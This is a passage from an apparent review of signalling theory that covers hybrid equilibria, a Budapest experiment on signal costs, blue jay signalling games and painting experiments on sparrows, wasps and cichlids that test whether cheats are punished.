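| Hybrid, signal costs 0.1 | All needy children and 43% of healthy ones | Feed 40% of children that signal | 0.05 | −0.03 |

Each gain in the table includes half of the relative's gain or loss. Parents would do slightly better here if signals didn't exist. If 60% of children were needy instead, parents would do best to feed every child without waiting for a signal, and both sides would then be better off than in the separating equilibrium. Bergstrom and Lachmann identified this difficulty with costly signals in 1997. It is hard to see why a population would evolve a costly way of communicating that leaves everyone worse off.

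In this example, lowering the signal's cost further leaves it as informative, but parents act on it less often. At a cost of 0.01, the same 43% of healthy children would beg, but parents would feed only 4% of all children that do.

In the replicator dynamics, populations circle around the hybrid equilibrium rather than settling at it, and the levels of lying and trust rise and fall. When few healthy children beg, parents benefit from trusting the signal, which makes false begging advantageous. As false begging spreads, parents do better to refuse, and healthy children then stop benefiting from begging. Field researchers could mistake such a population for an honest one with some noise.

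### Which outcome populations reach

According to Quanta Magazine, Kevin Zollman, Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger showed in 2013 that partial honesty is stable for both costly and cheap signals, and that simulated populations can reach it. They found these hybrid equilibria in models of both courtship and begging, so the result doesn't depend on signaller and receiver being relatives. The hybrid equilibrium's basin of attraction was about as large as that of fully honest costly signalling.

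In *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, Kane and Zollman (2015) tested whether this held for more than a few chosen examples. They generated 1,000 random versions of the Sir Philip Sidney game in which interests conflicted and a costly signal could sustain full honesty. For each version, they followed 1,000 random starting populations for 10,000 generations. In almost half of the games, hardly any starting populations became fully honest. Full honesty was more likely to evolve when the signal was less costly, though it still had to cost enough to deter healthy children.

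They then generated 1,000 games in which the signal's cost was too low for full honesty but allowed a hybrid equilibrium. Partial honesty was much more likely to evolve in these games than full honesty was in the first set. It evolved most readily when the cost was low but not close to zero. When the cost is near zero, the hybrid equilibrium is almost the same as pooling, because parents respond to so few signals.

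Kane and Zollman used a third set of games to test what happens when both outcomes are possible in the same population, since comparing the first two sets couldn't show this. Children had a high-cost signal that could support full honesty and a low-cost one that could support only partial honesty. The partially honest (hybrid) equilibrium had the larger basin of attraction in the vast majority of games. Full honesty did better only when both signals had very low costs for their type. Kane and Zollman concluded that partial honesty should be far more common in nature than either costly full honesty or no communication.

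That conclusion depends on drawing every cost and benefit evenly from a range between 0 and 1, and real families may cluster in a small part of that range. The simulations also leave out mutation and chance. Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025), in *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, later simulated individual agents with random events and found that populations could still reach and stay at hybrid equilibria under a range of signal costs. People can also reach these equilibria in the laboratory. Rubin, Bruner and colleagues (2020), in *Communication without common interest*, found partial communication when signal costs were too low to make full honesty worthwhile.

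### Whether free honesty can evolve

In the games that Kane and Zollman simulated, as in Godfray's model, a signal costs every child the same, so honest children can't avoid the cost that deters cheats. These results count against costly honesty, but they don't show whether a population could reach the cost-free honesty described in the 2001 proof.

Punished honesty can evolve in the free version of Hurd's two-signal game, in which faking costs 12 and acceptance is worth 10. A low-quality signaller loses at least 2 by faking, whatever receivers do, so replicator dynamics eliminate fakers. Once they are gone, only high-quality signallers send the strong signal, and receivers who accept it do better than receivers who ignore it. High-quality signallers lose nothing by sending it, even before receivers evolve to respond. If receivers do worse on average by accepting a signaller of unknown quality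 than by rejecting it, every population that starts with some of each strategy ends up honest.

If the strong signal costs honest signallers even a little, honesty is no longer guaranteed to evolve. Honest signallers lose by sending the signal while few receivers respond, so a population that starts with too few responsive receivers can evolve towards pooling. A low equilibrium cost therefore makes it easier for honesty to evolve.

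This argument assumes that faking costs 12 from the outset. That is reasonable if the cost comes from the faker's own body, but a socially imposed cost depends on how many receivers punish. If each punisher inflicts a loss of 12, a faker's expected loss is at least 10 only if 83% of receivers punish. Below that level, fakers gain on average whenever receivers believe the signal. Punishing is also most costly when fakers are common, because punishers must fight more often. Socially imposed honesty can therefore be cost-free once it exists but hard to establish, unless punishers benefit from punishing or receivers already have another reason to attack the kind of signaller that bluffs.

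### Costly signals that reveal nothing

An evolutionary model can also produce costly signals that aren't honest signals of anything. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) simulates agents that can send any of 100 signals, each with a random production cost between 0 and 0.5. No signal has a fixed meaning or needs to reveal a hidden quality. Each agent inherits a tendency to send certain signals and a rule for which signals from its partners to reward with cooperation. Agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring.

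The agents play one of three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Signals with substantial costs became common in this game because they attracted enough cooperation to outweigh the cost. A signal's net benefit predicted how common it was more reliably than its cost did. This is partly built into the model, since agents with higher payoffs have more offspring. The more informative result is that cost alone was a poor predictor, especially when new signalling habits arose very slowly or very quickly.

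No signal stayed successful for long in the prisoner's dilemma. Once a signal was common, defecting against agents who sent it became more profitable, and the population switched to another signal. A simplified version of the model that tracked only average behaviour predicted that cooperation would die out. To reproduce the partial cooperation in the full simulation, Abolhasani and colleagues had to add a temporary advantage for rare signals.

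The result was different in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. The agents had little reason to exploit a successful signal, and the population settled on a narrow range of low-cost signals.

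## Laboratory games that vary the two costs separately

In a laboratory game, the experimenter can set separate costs for honest and false signals. Field researchers seldom get to see what a false signal costs. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, set the two costs separately for 196 students in Budapest, who played a version of Hurd's two-signal game for money. The closest earlier experiment, by Rubin and colleagues, had compared a game with conflicting interests to one with shared interests, so it couldn't show whether costs or trade-offs had kept the signals partly honest.

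### The game and its nine treatments

In each round, the computer made half the students signallers and half receivers, and assigned high quality to half the signallers. The signaller picked one of two signs, and the receiver then decided whether to give the signaller a resource. Any signaller who got the resource earned 1,200 forints. A receiver earned 1,200 forints for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing it to a low-quality one.

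To avoid loaded words, the experimenters called high-quality signallers "blue" and low-quality ones "yellow", and used symbols such as a circle or a pair of square brackets as signs. After each round, the students learned the signaller's type and whether their decision had succeeded, and then the computer reshuffled roles and partners. Each group of 12, 16 or 20 students played three of the nine treatments, for 20 rounds each. At the end, every student received 1,000 forints for attending plus their earnings from one randomly chosen round.

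The treatments differed only in how much the signals cost. The table lists the cost of the weak signal and then the strong one, in forints, with bonuses shown as negative costs.

| Cost structure | Low quality, in all treatments | High quality, negative equilibrium cost | High quality, zero equilibrium cost | High quality, positive equilibrium cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-off | 0 / 0 | −100 / −100 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
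| Uniform trade-off | 0 / 1,500 | −1,600 / −100 | −1,500 / 0 | −1,400 / 100 |
| Trade-off harsher for low quality | 0 / 1,500 | −300 / −100 | −200 / 0 | −100 / 100 |

The equilibrium cost, which a high-quality signaller pays for the strong signal, is −100, 0 or 100 forints. Számadó and colleagues interpreted the handicap principle as predicting honesty whenever this cost is positive, regardless of the cost structure. They interpreted later game theory as predicting honesty under the harsher trade-off, regardless of the equilibrium cost.

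### One treatment worked through

One treatment combines the harsher trade-off with zero equilibrium cost. A low-quality signaller can send the weak signal for free or the strong one for 1,500 forints. A high-quality signaller gets a bonus of 200 for the weak signal and pays nothing for the strong one. If receivers reward only the strong signal, a low-quality signaller who fakes it wins 1,200 but pays 1,500, losing 300. A high-quality signaller earns 1,200 with the strong signal and only 200 with the weak one.

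In Hurd's terms, the strong signal costs low-quality signallers an extra 1,500 and high-quality signallers an extra 200. The prize of 1,200 lies between these two costs, so honesty is an equilibrium.

The students didn't trust signals completely, however. Under the harsher trade-off, receivers gave the resource in response to 80.4% of strong signals and 36.3% of weak ones. The last column below shows what each choice would have earned on average at these rates.

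| Signaller and signal | Cost | Earnings if receivers trust signals fully | Average earnings at the students' actual response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality, weak | 0 | 0 | 436 |
| Low quality, strong | 1,500 | −300 | −535 |
| High quality, weak | −200 | 200 | 636 |
| High quality, strong | 0 | 1,200 | 965 |

Honesty was still the best choice for both types, but because receivers did not fully trust the signals, a high-quality signaller gained only 329 forints from it instead of 1,000. Sending the strong signal means giving up the bonus of 200 forints, so it pays only if it raises the chance of winning the prize by more than about 17 percentage points. With the students' responses, it raised that chance by 44 points. In a group where receivers had not yet learned to tell the signs apart, a high-quality signaller would have done better with the weak signal.

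No amount of trust could have made faking profitable. Even if the strong signal had guaranteed the prize and the weak one had ruled it out, a fake would have lost 300 forints. A failed fake would have lost 1,500, more than the 1,000 forints students received for attending. If their losses had been capped at that fee, a successful fake would still have left them worse off than an honest weak signal that won nothing.

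### What the students did

Signallers were honest if they had high quality and sent the strong signal, or had low quality and sent the weak one. Receivers trusted the signal if they rewarded a strong one or refused a weak one, and they were accurate if they rewarded a high-quality signaller or refused a low-quality one. Random choices would score about 50% on all three measures.

| Treatments | Honest choices | Trusting responses | Accurate decisions |
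|---|---|---|---|
| Negative equilibrium cost | 59.4% | 55.6% | 54.8% |
| Zero equilibrium cost | 57.0% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| Positive equilibrium cost | 60.3% | 56.6% | 51.5% |
| No trade-off | 49.1% | 50.4% | 48.2% |
| Uniform trade-off | 55.9% | 51.1% | 51.8% |
| Trade-off harsher for low quality | 71.0% | 66.4% | 58.1% |

Changing the cost structure made a statistically significant difference to honesty, trust and accuracy (*p* < 0.001 for all three), but changing the equilibrium cost did not (*p* = 0.09 for honesty). These tests treat thousands of choices by 196 people as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. But Számadó and colleagues also fitted regressions that allowed for repeated choices and differences between sessions, and the harsher trade-off still produced honest signalling that strengthened over the rounds.

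By the last rounds under the harsher trade-off, the heavy cost of cheating had nearly stopped the lying, and more than 90% of low-quality signallers sent the weak signal. But only about 65% of high-quality signallers sent the strong one, and their failure to do so accounted for most of the remaining errors.

Receivers also made errors. If they had followed every signal, their accuracy would have matched the signallers' honesty, at 71%. It was only 58.1%, mainly because they rewarded more than a third of weak signals. In the last rounds, at least 72% of weak signals came from low-quality signallers, so receivers would have earned more by refusing all weak signals.

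Számadó and colleagues suggest several reasons why honesty was imperfect. Twenty rounds may have been too few to learn the best strategy, especially where it meant turning down a larger bonus. A bigger difference between gains and costs might have made the best choice easier to see. Some people may also be more inclined to tell the truth than others, in which case a perfectly honest equilibrium may be impossible to reach.

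Some students were more honest than their payoffs warranted. Under the uniform trade-off, a high-quality signaller gave up 1,500 forints by sending the strong signal, which raised the chance of winning the prize from 51.6% to 79.2%, a gain worth only about 331 forints. Yet high-quality signallers sent the strong signal more often than low-quality ones did. Because the students kept switching roles, they may have favoured a convention that would help them as receivers in later rounds. They may also have disliked lying. The small stakes could also have contributed, since only one of a student's 60 or so rounds counted for payment, and an average sacrifice of about 1,170 forints in one round therefore lowered expected earnings by only about 20.

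### Why the test of equilibrium cost was weak

The equilibrium cost ranged from a bonus of 100 forints to a charge of 100, while the trade-off reached 1,500. The largest charge was only a twelfth of the prize. A manipulation this small could easily have no visible effect, even if the handicap principle is right.

A larger charge applied in the same way would hardly have improved the test. Within each row of the cost table, moving from one equilibrium cost to the next adds 100 forints to both of the high-quality signaller's options. Under the harsher trade-off, for instance, the weak and strong signals cost −300 and −100, then −200 and 0, then −100 and 100. The strong signal always costs 200 more, so a student who wants to earn as much as possible should choose the same signal in all three treatments. The results show that people mostly ignored a sum they would pay or receive whichever signal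 they chose, as almost any theory of signalling would predict.

The claim that honest signals were free, or better than free, also depends on taking a payment of nothing as the zero point. If sending the weak signal counts as not signalling, an honest strong signal cost 200 forints in all three treatments with the harsher trade-off, and no treatment in the experiment made honesty both possible and free. Számadó and colleagues emphasise that honesty was highest when the equilibrium cost was negative. However, they found no significant effect of equilibrium cost under this trade-off in their regressions, so the result is weak evidence that a bonus increases honesty.

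The comparison between cost structures is more informative, because it changes what signallers gain or lose by choosing one signal over the other.

| Cost structure | Extra cost of the strong signal to high quality | Extra cost to low quality | What prevents an honest equilibrium | Honest choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade-off | 0 | 0 | Faking is free | 49.1% |
| Uniform | 1,500 | 1,500 | Honesty costs more than the prize | 55.9% |
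| Harsher for low quality | 200 | 1,500 | Nothing | 71.0% |

Moving from the uniform to the harsher trade-off keeps the cost of cheating at 1,500 but lowers the extra cost of an honest strong signal from 1,500 to 200. Honesty rises by 15 percentage points. This increase is the experiment's best evidence against the idea that honest signallers must bear a heavy cost.

Comparing the harsher trade-off with no trade-off doesn't isolate the effect of making faking more costly, because when both signs cost the same, students have no cue to which one is "strong", and groups can settle on opposite meanings. High-quality signallers favoured one sign in half the groups and the other sign in the rest. Averaging over the groups hides any such conventions, so 49.1% understates how informative the signs were within a group.

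Számadó and colleagues therefore relabelled the signs, group by group, so that "strong" meant whichever sign high-quality signallers used more. High-quality signallers then had about 45% lower odds of sending the weak signal than low-quality ones. Some of this difference comes from the relabelling itself, which would produce a difference even if signallers chose at random. Receivers treated the two signs more differently as the rounds went on, which suggests that some of the conventions were real, but their accuracy was still no better than guessing.

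The experiment also lacks a treatment in which the strong signal is expensive but still worth faking. If the signal cost both types an extra 600 forints, a faker whom receivers trusted would still gain 600. A strict believer in costly signals would expect the extra cost to keep people honest, while game theory predicts that they would lie. A fuller test could hold the extra cost of faking at 1,500 and set the extra cost of honesty at 0, 500 and 1,000, then hold the cost of honesty at 500 and lower the cost of faking from 1,500 to 700. The 2001 argument predicts that honesty could survive throughout the first series but would fail in the second once faking cost less than the prize.

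### Whose handicap hypothesis failed

Probably no defender of handicaps holds the hypothesis that failed in Budapest. It predicts honesty even with no trade-off, as long as high-quality signallers pay 100 forints. In that treatment, high-quality signallers pay 100 forints whichever sign they choose, and low-quality signallers pay nothing. Nobody has a reason to choose one sign over the other, and the payment is closer to a tax on high quality than to a cost of signalling.

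Számadó had described the hypothesis differently a few years earlier. *Why does costly signalling evolve?* (Számadó and Penn, 2015) summarised it as the idea that low-quality individuals cannot bear the cost of dishonest signals. On that reading, a treatment in which a low-quality signaller can send either sign at no cost is not a suitable test for a handicap.

The version that Chisausky and colleagues defend requires signals to cost worse signallers more. Only the harsher trade-off meets this requirement, and it was the one that produced informative signals. They also accept that honest signals can be nearly free. They and their critics therefore predict the same results for all nine treatments. The results count against Zahavi's claim that the burden itself makes a signal honest. If a strong signal with a price of zero counts as free, they also count against Grafen's claim that every honest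 signal of quality must be a handicap.

### Blue jays that could lie

Before the Budapest study, Polnaszek and Stephens had already changed the cost of a signal and measured lying directly in an experiment with blue jays, reported in *Why not lie?* (2014). They trained pairs of jays to play a signalling game in neighbouring cages. Red lights that only the signaller could see showed whether the state of the current trial was "true" or "false". The signaller then hopped onto one of two perches, and the receiver responded by choosing a perch on the same side or the opposite side.

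Polnaszek and Stephens ran a game between two birds, a signaller and a receiver. They set the cost of the signal by making the signaller fly back and forth between perches before it could use the signalling perch. In one condition, both birds earned food when the receiver's choice matched the state. In the other, the receiver still earned food only for a match, but the signaller did better if the receiver acted as though the state were true, whether or not it was.

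When the birds' interests matched, the signallers were consistently honest, whatever the cost of signalling. When their interests conflicted, the signallers often lied if the cost was low, and lied much less as it rose. Receivers followed the signals more often when the signals were reliable. Polnaszek and Stephens concluded that costs enforced honesty, and presented this as support for the handicap principle.

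The payoffs explain both results. Let a trusted signal be worth 1 to the signaller in the true state and *g* in the false state, and let the signal cost *c* in either state. Honest signalling requires

*g* < *c* < 1.

When interests match, *g* is negative because the signaller loses food by misleading the receiver, so even a free signal is honest. When interests conflict, *g* is positive, and *c* has to exceed it for the signal to be honest. If *g* is 0.6, a liar gains 0.4 from a signal that costs 0.2 but loses 0.2 from one that costs 0.8. An honest jay gains 1 from being believed, but keeps only 0.2 of that after the higher cost.

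The honest jay bears a cost of 0.8 only because the experimenters imposed the same cost in both states. As Számadó and Penn pointed out, they could have required the extra flights only when the state was false, which would have removed the cost of honest signals without changing the cost of lying. The jay experiment shows that some cost was needed to deter lying, but can't show that honest signallers had to bear it. When the cost is the same in both states, equilibrium cost and the cost of cheating rise and fall together, as they do in Godfray's model of begging.

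Számadó and Penn had several other objections to reading the result as support for handicaps:

- Zahavi presented the handicap principle as a general explanation of honest signals, yet the jays' signals were honest without a cost when interests matched.
- Zahavi thought that receivers had to be able to perceive the waste, but the receivers in this experiment couldn't see the flights.
- The lights changed what a signal was worth to a bird without changing its ability to bear the cost. Grafen's model requires the same signal to cost worse signallers more.
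- A common definition of a handicap counts only costs beyond those needed to transmit the signal. The experiment didn't separate the two, and nobody has proposed how to measure the extra part.

They also argued that the result fits the index hypothesis better, since the jays couldn't use the signalling perch without making the flights. This argument is less convincing, because an index is supposed to be impossible to fake, and the jays readily faked their signals when few flights were required. A jay could lie by making the flights if the lie was worth the effort.

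Their last objection is that jays learning to signal honestly for food pellets show how individuals respond to rewards, but not whether natural selection would favour the costs that produced the honesty. Számadó and Penn still praised the experiment as clever and called it a proof of concept. They also said that critics of the handicap hypothesis don't deny that signal costs can maintain honesty.

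In their reply, *Why are signals reliable?*, Polnaszek and Stephens (2015) wrote that signal costs can be necessary for honesty, though not in all circumstances, and tried to reconcile the two camps. In their own game, a cost was necessary whenever interests conflicted, and the experimenter chose who bore it.

### Fines, disclosure and the dislike of lying

The 1,500-forint charge in the Budapest game could also be called a fine. Under the harsher trade-off, it applied to every fake signal and no honest one, like the lawsuits in the used-car market with spoken claims. The computer imposed it automatically, so every fake was detected and nobody had to decide whether to punish.

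Punishment is less dependable when people impose it. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) uses a model and a laboratory experiment to study rule-breaking in general, rather than lying. It separates the direct effect of a larger fine on potential offenders from the effect once punishers also adjust their behaviour. Under legal uncertainty, a larger fine may weaken deterrence by making people less willing to punish.

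The probability of punishment, *p*, may fall as the fine, *F*, rises, and this can reduce the expected penalty. A fine of 200 imposed on 5% of lies has an expected value of 10. If doubling the fine to 400 makes punishers so reluctant that they impose it on only 2% of lies, the expected penalty drops to 8, and a lie worth 10 becomes profitable. An experimenter who fixes the probability in advance would miss this effect.

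Sender–receiver experiments, in which one player sends another a message that may be false, have given mixed results on the effect of punishment. Giving receivers a 50% chance of learning afterwards what the sender had done reduced some kinds of deception, even without a fine. Senders apparently cared how they would look, which made exposure part of the cost of cheating.

People also gain and lose things other than money by lying. Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025) ran games with free messages in which the players' interests sometimes conflicted and sometimes matched. Some senders seemed to have a personal cost of lying. Yet senders also deceived receivers whose interests matched their own, and miscommunication was more common than in earlier experiments. Cabrales and colleagues attribute this to senders who would rather lie than let the receiver end up with more than they did.

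Both motives change the penalty that honesty requires. Let *m* be a sender's personal cost of lying, and *e* the value the sender puts on keeping the receiver from getting ahead. Lying then doesn't pay if

*pF* + *m* ≥ *V* + *e*.

If a sender gains 10 from lying (*V* = 10), dislikes lying by 4 and does not envy the receiver, an expected penalty of 6 is enough to deter the lie. If the same sender also values holding the receiver back at 7, the penalty has to be 13. If lying loses this envious sender 2 (*V* = −2), the sender will still lie when there is no penalty, because the value of holding the receiver back (7) exceeds the loss and the dislike of lying combined (6).

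Experimenters set *p*, *F* and *V* but can't set *m* or *e*, so they shouldn't expect lying to stop exactly where the expected fine equals the prize. They can still test whether lying falls as the expected fine rises. The same unseen motives may explain why some students in Budapest gave up money to signal honestly. They also make it risky to infer the cost of cheating from an experimenter's payment table alone.

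## Experiments and measurements on animals

Biologists who study animals have to discover the costs of signalling, which the experimenters set themselves in the student and blue jay games. Observing normal animals reveals only the equilibrium cost. To find the cost of cheating, a biologist has to create a cheat, for example by painting a weak animal to look like a strong one, and see what happens to it.

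Comparing normal animals can make a costly signal look as if it helps them survive. Számadó and colleagues point out that males with larger sexual ornaments often live longer, and explain this with an idea from the biologists van Noordwijk and de Jong. Money spent on a house can't be spent on a car, yet people with big houses often have big cars too, because they are richer. Likewise, a male in good condition can grow a larger ornament than a male in poor condition and still outlive him.

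When experimenters alter an animal, other animals may react to the handling, the smell of the paint or an odd appearance. Experiments therefore need controls that go through the same treatment without acquiring a false signal.

### Dyed sparrows

Harris' sparrows winter in flocks of mixed ages, and their heads and bibs vary in darkness. In the 1970s the biologist Sievert Rohwer dyed pale first-year birds to look like adults. Stanford University's *Bird Badges* reports that undyed first-year birds avoided the dyed ones at first, and that the dyed birds then began to dominate them. Other birds evidently treated dark plumage as a sign of status, so a false signal could benefit the bird displaying it.

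Cheating was less successful among birds of higher rank. When Rohwer dyed subordinates to look like dominants, established dominants kept challenging and persecuting them, and many of the cheats failed to rise in rank. Dyeing dark-eyed juncos produced a similar result. This is roughly what we would expect from a socially imposed cost, but the residents might also have attacked a dyed bird because it looked unfamiliar.

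To separate these explanations, Rohwer gave some of the dyed birds testosterone as well, and these birds did rise in status. They looked just as unfamiliar as the birds that had only been dyed, so appearance alone can't explain why the residents persecuted one group and gave way to the other. Perhaps the residents object to a bird that looks dominant but doesn't behave that way. But the hormone may also have made the birds fight harder, in which case they won their rank by fighting.

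Flock mates may also know each other. *Plumage colouration as a signal of social status*, a review of research on birds, describes a long debate over whether winter plumage varies to advertise status or to help birds recognise individuals. In some species with small, stable flocks, recognition is enough to explain the variation. In others, experiments suggest that plumage does signal status. Birds in an established flock may already know that a flock mate dyed to look dominant is weak, so how they treat it is a poor guide to how strangers would respond to the same signal.

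### Painted wasps

Experiments on paper wasps avoid this problem by using strangers. *Polistes dominulus* has black spots on its face, which Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale scored for "brokenness", an index that combines the number of spots with the curviness of their edges. Among the ten or so queens in a colony, those with more broken patterns tend to be larger and to rank higher. In 2004 Tibbetts and Dale used model-aeroplane paint to raise or lower the brokenness of wasps' faces. Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* reported that altering the pattern aggravated fights, while paint that preserved a wasp's natural spots did not.

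Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, changed wasps' behaviour as well as their appearance to test whether other wasps punish inaccurate signallers. According to Scientific American's *Paper Wasps Punish Phonies*, some wasps were painted with faces that advertised more fighting ability than they had, while their controls were painted over their own markings. Other wasps received a hormone that made them more aggressive, and their controls received a hormone that didn't. Each treated wasp then spent two hours with an unaltered wasp it had never met, and Tibbetts watched to see which would mount and subdue the other.

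Any treatment that broke the match between a wasp's face and its fighting ability disrupted the contest. The Ann Arbor Chronicle's *UM* (2010) reports that opponents bullied deceptive wasps, whether they falsely appeared aggressive or weak. The hormone result alone is ambiguous, because a more aggressive wasp may provoke more retaliation whatever its face looks like. The painted wasps are better evidence, since paint doesn't make a wasp more aggressive.

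Tibbetts also suggested one reason why a wasp would punish a cheat, even though punishing usually has a cost for the punisher. During a contest, the punisher may realise that its opponent is weaker than its face suggests. If it had trusted the signal, it would have given up rank for nothing. On this account, "punishment" is slightly too strong a word, because the wasp may simply be fighting for a position that it now expects to win, and the cheat suffers as a result.

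The findings may not hold for the whole species. Other researchers have repeatedly challenged the claim that the wasps' facial patterns signal status. In some populations faces hardly vary, and how much wasps rely on faces to judge rivals differs from place to place. *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* compared six populations and found large differences in how broken the facial patterns were. Wasps with parasites had less broken patterns, and body size and temperature were also related to the pattern. Failing to find status signalling in one population therefore needn't contradict finding it in another, though it does rule out a general claim about paper wasps.

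The link with parasites also makes the role of punishment harder to judge. If parasites reduce brokenness during development, a wasp in poor condition may grow a less impressive face even where rivals don't punish bluffers. The paint experiments change the face after development, so they can show that rivals attack a wasp with a false face, but not how many wasps would grow false faces if the attacks stopped.

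### A fish and its reflection

The experiment that follows the theory most closely used the Princess of Burundi cichlid (*Neolamprologus brichardi*), a fish that lives in groups with a strict hierarchy. A black horizontal stripe on its face darkens or pales within seconds as pigment moves inside its cells, so the signal costs very little to produce. In *Real-time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal* (2017), Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues aimed to measure the extra cost of a false stripe.

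To find out what the stripe signals, the researchers first staged 20 fights of 20 minutes each between fish of the same sex and similar size. The stripes at the start didn't predict which fish would win, but by the end the winners had dark stripes and the losers' stripes had paled. The stripe therefore signals the fish's current willingness to fight rather than its lasting strength.

Bachmann and colleagues then artificially darkened the stripes, lightened them or applied a sham treatment as a control. Each fish received two of the three treatments in random order and faced a mirror each time. Cichlids attack their reflections, so the mirror gave each fish an opponent of exactly its own size and condition.

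| Stripe | Attacks, relative to controls | How much sooner attacks began |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 1 | – |
| Paled | 1.5 times as many | 1.2 times (weak evidence, *p* = 0.095) |
| Darkened | 2.6 times as many | 1.7 times |

Attacks were lowest for the natural stripe and higher when the stripe was darker or paler. These results don't fit a signal that is honest because only a strong fish can bear its cost. With such a signal, as Bachmann and colleagues had reasoned, fish should be wary of a dark stripe and readiest to attack a pale one, so attacks would rise steadily as the stripe got paler.

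The results also do not fit a penalty for exaggeration alone, under which the paled fish would have been attacked no more than the controls. Paling raised the number of attacks by 50%, compared with 160% for darkening. Lachmann and colleagues expected people not to punish understatement because it does listeners no harm. It may do harm among animals, since a rival that looks ready to give way and then fights can draw its opponent into a contest the opponent would have avoided. Penalties for both exaggeration and understatement are compatible with the 2001 result. Honest signals can still have no cost if the cost is lowest at the truth, and the penalty for understatement gives signallers another reason to be honest.

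The fish may have attacked partly because the face in the mirror looked strange, since the darkened stripes were darker than any unaltered stripe and the paled ones were paler. The sham treatment controls for handling but not for strangeness. Strangeness alone wouldn't explain why darkened stripes drew 1.6 times as many attacks as paled ones, unless the darkened stripes also looked stranger. A better test would use stripes within the natural range but at the wrong moment, such as a normal dark stripe on a fish that has just lost a fight.

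The mirror also makes it hard to tell which signals are dishonest, because a reflection is always exactly as aggressive as the fish looking at it. When a fish attacks, a pale stripe on the reflection is inconsistent with the reflection's behaviour and a dark stripe is consistent with it, yet dark stripes drew the most attacks. The fish may have been responding to a threat rather than detecting a bluff. Bachmann and colleagues accept that attacks on an enhanced signal aren't sufficient evidence that retaliation keeps it honest. The response to paled stripes makes their case stronger than earlier ones.

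The fish with the false stripe attacked its own reflection, and no other fish attacked it. The experimenters treated its attacks as a measure of what a cheat would receive from others. But a live rival might have backed down, whereas a reflection returns every attack at once, so the figure of 2.6 is best read as a measure of provocation.

### Sparrows that bluffed and got away with it

The strongest contrary evidence comes from white-crowned sparrows. Adults have black-and-white crowns, young birds brown-and-tan ones, and birds with brighter crowns usually dominate. In *Experiments on the Control of Deceptive Signals of Status in White-Crowned Sparrows*, Fugle and Rothstein (1987) painted the crowns of young females, which rank lowest, to look like those of adult males. The controls were young females with crowns painted in the usual young colours or left unpainted. If dominant birds punish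 bluffers, the false adults should have been attacked more than the controls.

Fugle and Rothstein released the birds into two wild flocks in California. The false adults won 11 of 31 encounters with other young birds, and the controls won 4 of 52. Neither group beat a real adult. Real adults attacked the false adults 12 times, close to the 12.8 expected if they had chosen their victims at random.

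With only twelve attacks, the experiment could have missed a modest increase in aggression. If adults had been one and a half times as likely to attack a false adult as a control, a count this low would still occur about one time in nine, assuming the attacks were independent. But an increase as large as the one in the fish would almost certainly have shown up.

The researchers also put birds into two outdoor aviaries, where they recorded many more attacks. The table shows their counts divided by the number of birds in each group.

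| Attackers | First aviary: false adults | First aviary: controls | Second aviary: false adults | Second aviary: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult males | 16.2 | 23.0 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| Adult females | 7.4 | 15.5 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Young males | 20.0 | 20.3 | 0.2 | 11.2 |

Every statistically significant difference favoured the false adults. Adults of both sexes attacked them less in the first aviary, and young males almost stopped attacking them in the second. One false adult died partway through the first trial, so the true rates there are slightly higher, but not by enough to change the result. In the second aviary the false adults also fed closer to dominant birds than the controls did, which gave the dominants more chances to attack them.

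Fugle and Rothstein reported finding no social cost of cheating and concluded that the stability of the signal remained unexplained. Laubach (2013) likewise calls successful bluffing in this species potentially "cost-free", which may go too far, because paint gives a bird a false signal without making it grow one. The experiment could therefore detect a socially imposed cost but not a production cost. A young female that grew an adult crown might bear such a cost during the moult. She might also attract predators, a possibility that Fugle and Rothstein raised. The paint wore off after about two weeks, too soon to reveal a small change in survival.

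The experiment shows that we can't assume punishment keeps a badge honest just because the badge is little burden to carry. The false adults gained food and rank from their false badges, and no other bird punished them for it.

### The house sparrow's bib

The sparrow in Lachmann and colleagues' argument advertised fighting ability with a throat patch. The textbook example of such a badge is the male house sparrow's black bib, but later evidence has weakened the case for it. *Meta-analysis challenges a textbook example of status signalling and demonstrates publication bias* (Sánchez-Tójar, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2018) combined 13 published studies with six unpublished data sets to test whether males with larger bibs rank higher.

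Across 85 estimates, the average effect relating sparrows' bib size to their rank was 0.23, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.45. On the scale used, 0.10 is a small effect, 0.31 a medium one and 0.55 a large one. Taken at face value, an effect of 0.23 means that bib size accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank, so a sparrow that relied on bibs to choose its opponents would often choose badly.

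The link between bib and rank was much stronger in published studies, where the average effect was about 0.4, than in the unpublished data, where it was −0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Effects in published studies also shrank over the years. Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues see this as evidence of publication bias, although a standard statistical check for missing studies found none, perhaps because there were too few estimates. Some of the unpublished data came from researchers who had never tested for a link between bib and rank, so disappointing results weren't the only reason the data had gone unpublished.

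Bibs could still carry information, because the interval includes a medium effect and most of the studies were very small. The median group had six birds, and a typical published test had only an 8.5% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Bibs might matter in some populations or among strangers, who have most to gain from judging each other quickly. They may also matter more to females choosing mates than to rivals, though the evidence for that is mixed as well.

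The meta-analysis by Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues tests whether the house sparrow's bib gives rivals any information, which is a more basic question than what keeps the signal honest. If it doesn't, the bib's low cost is not evidence that honest signals can have a low cost. Correlations between bib and rank also can't show what happens to a bird that bluffs. The meta-analysis found only two experiments on the bib, and both were inconclusive.

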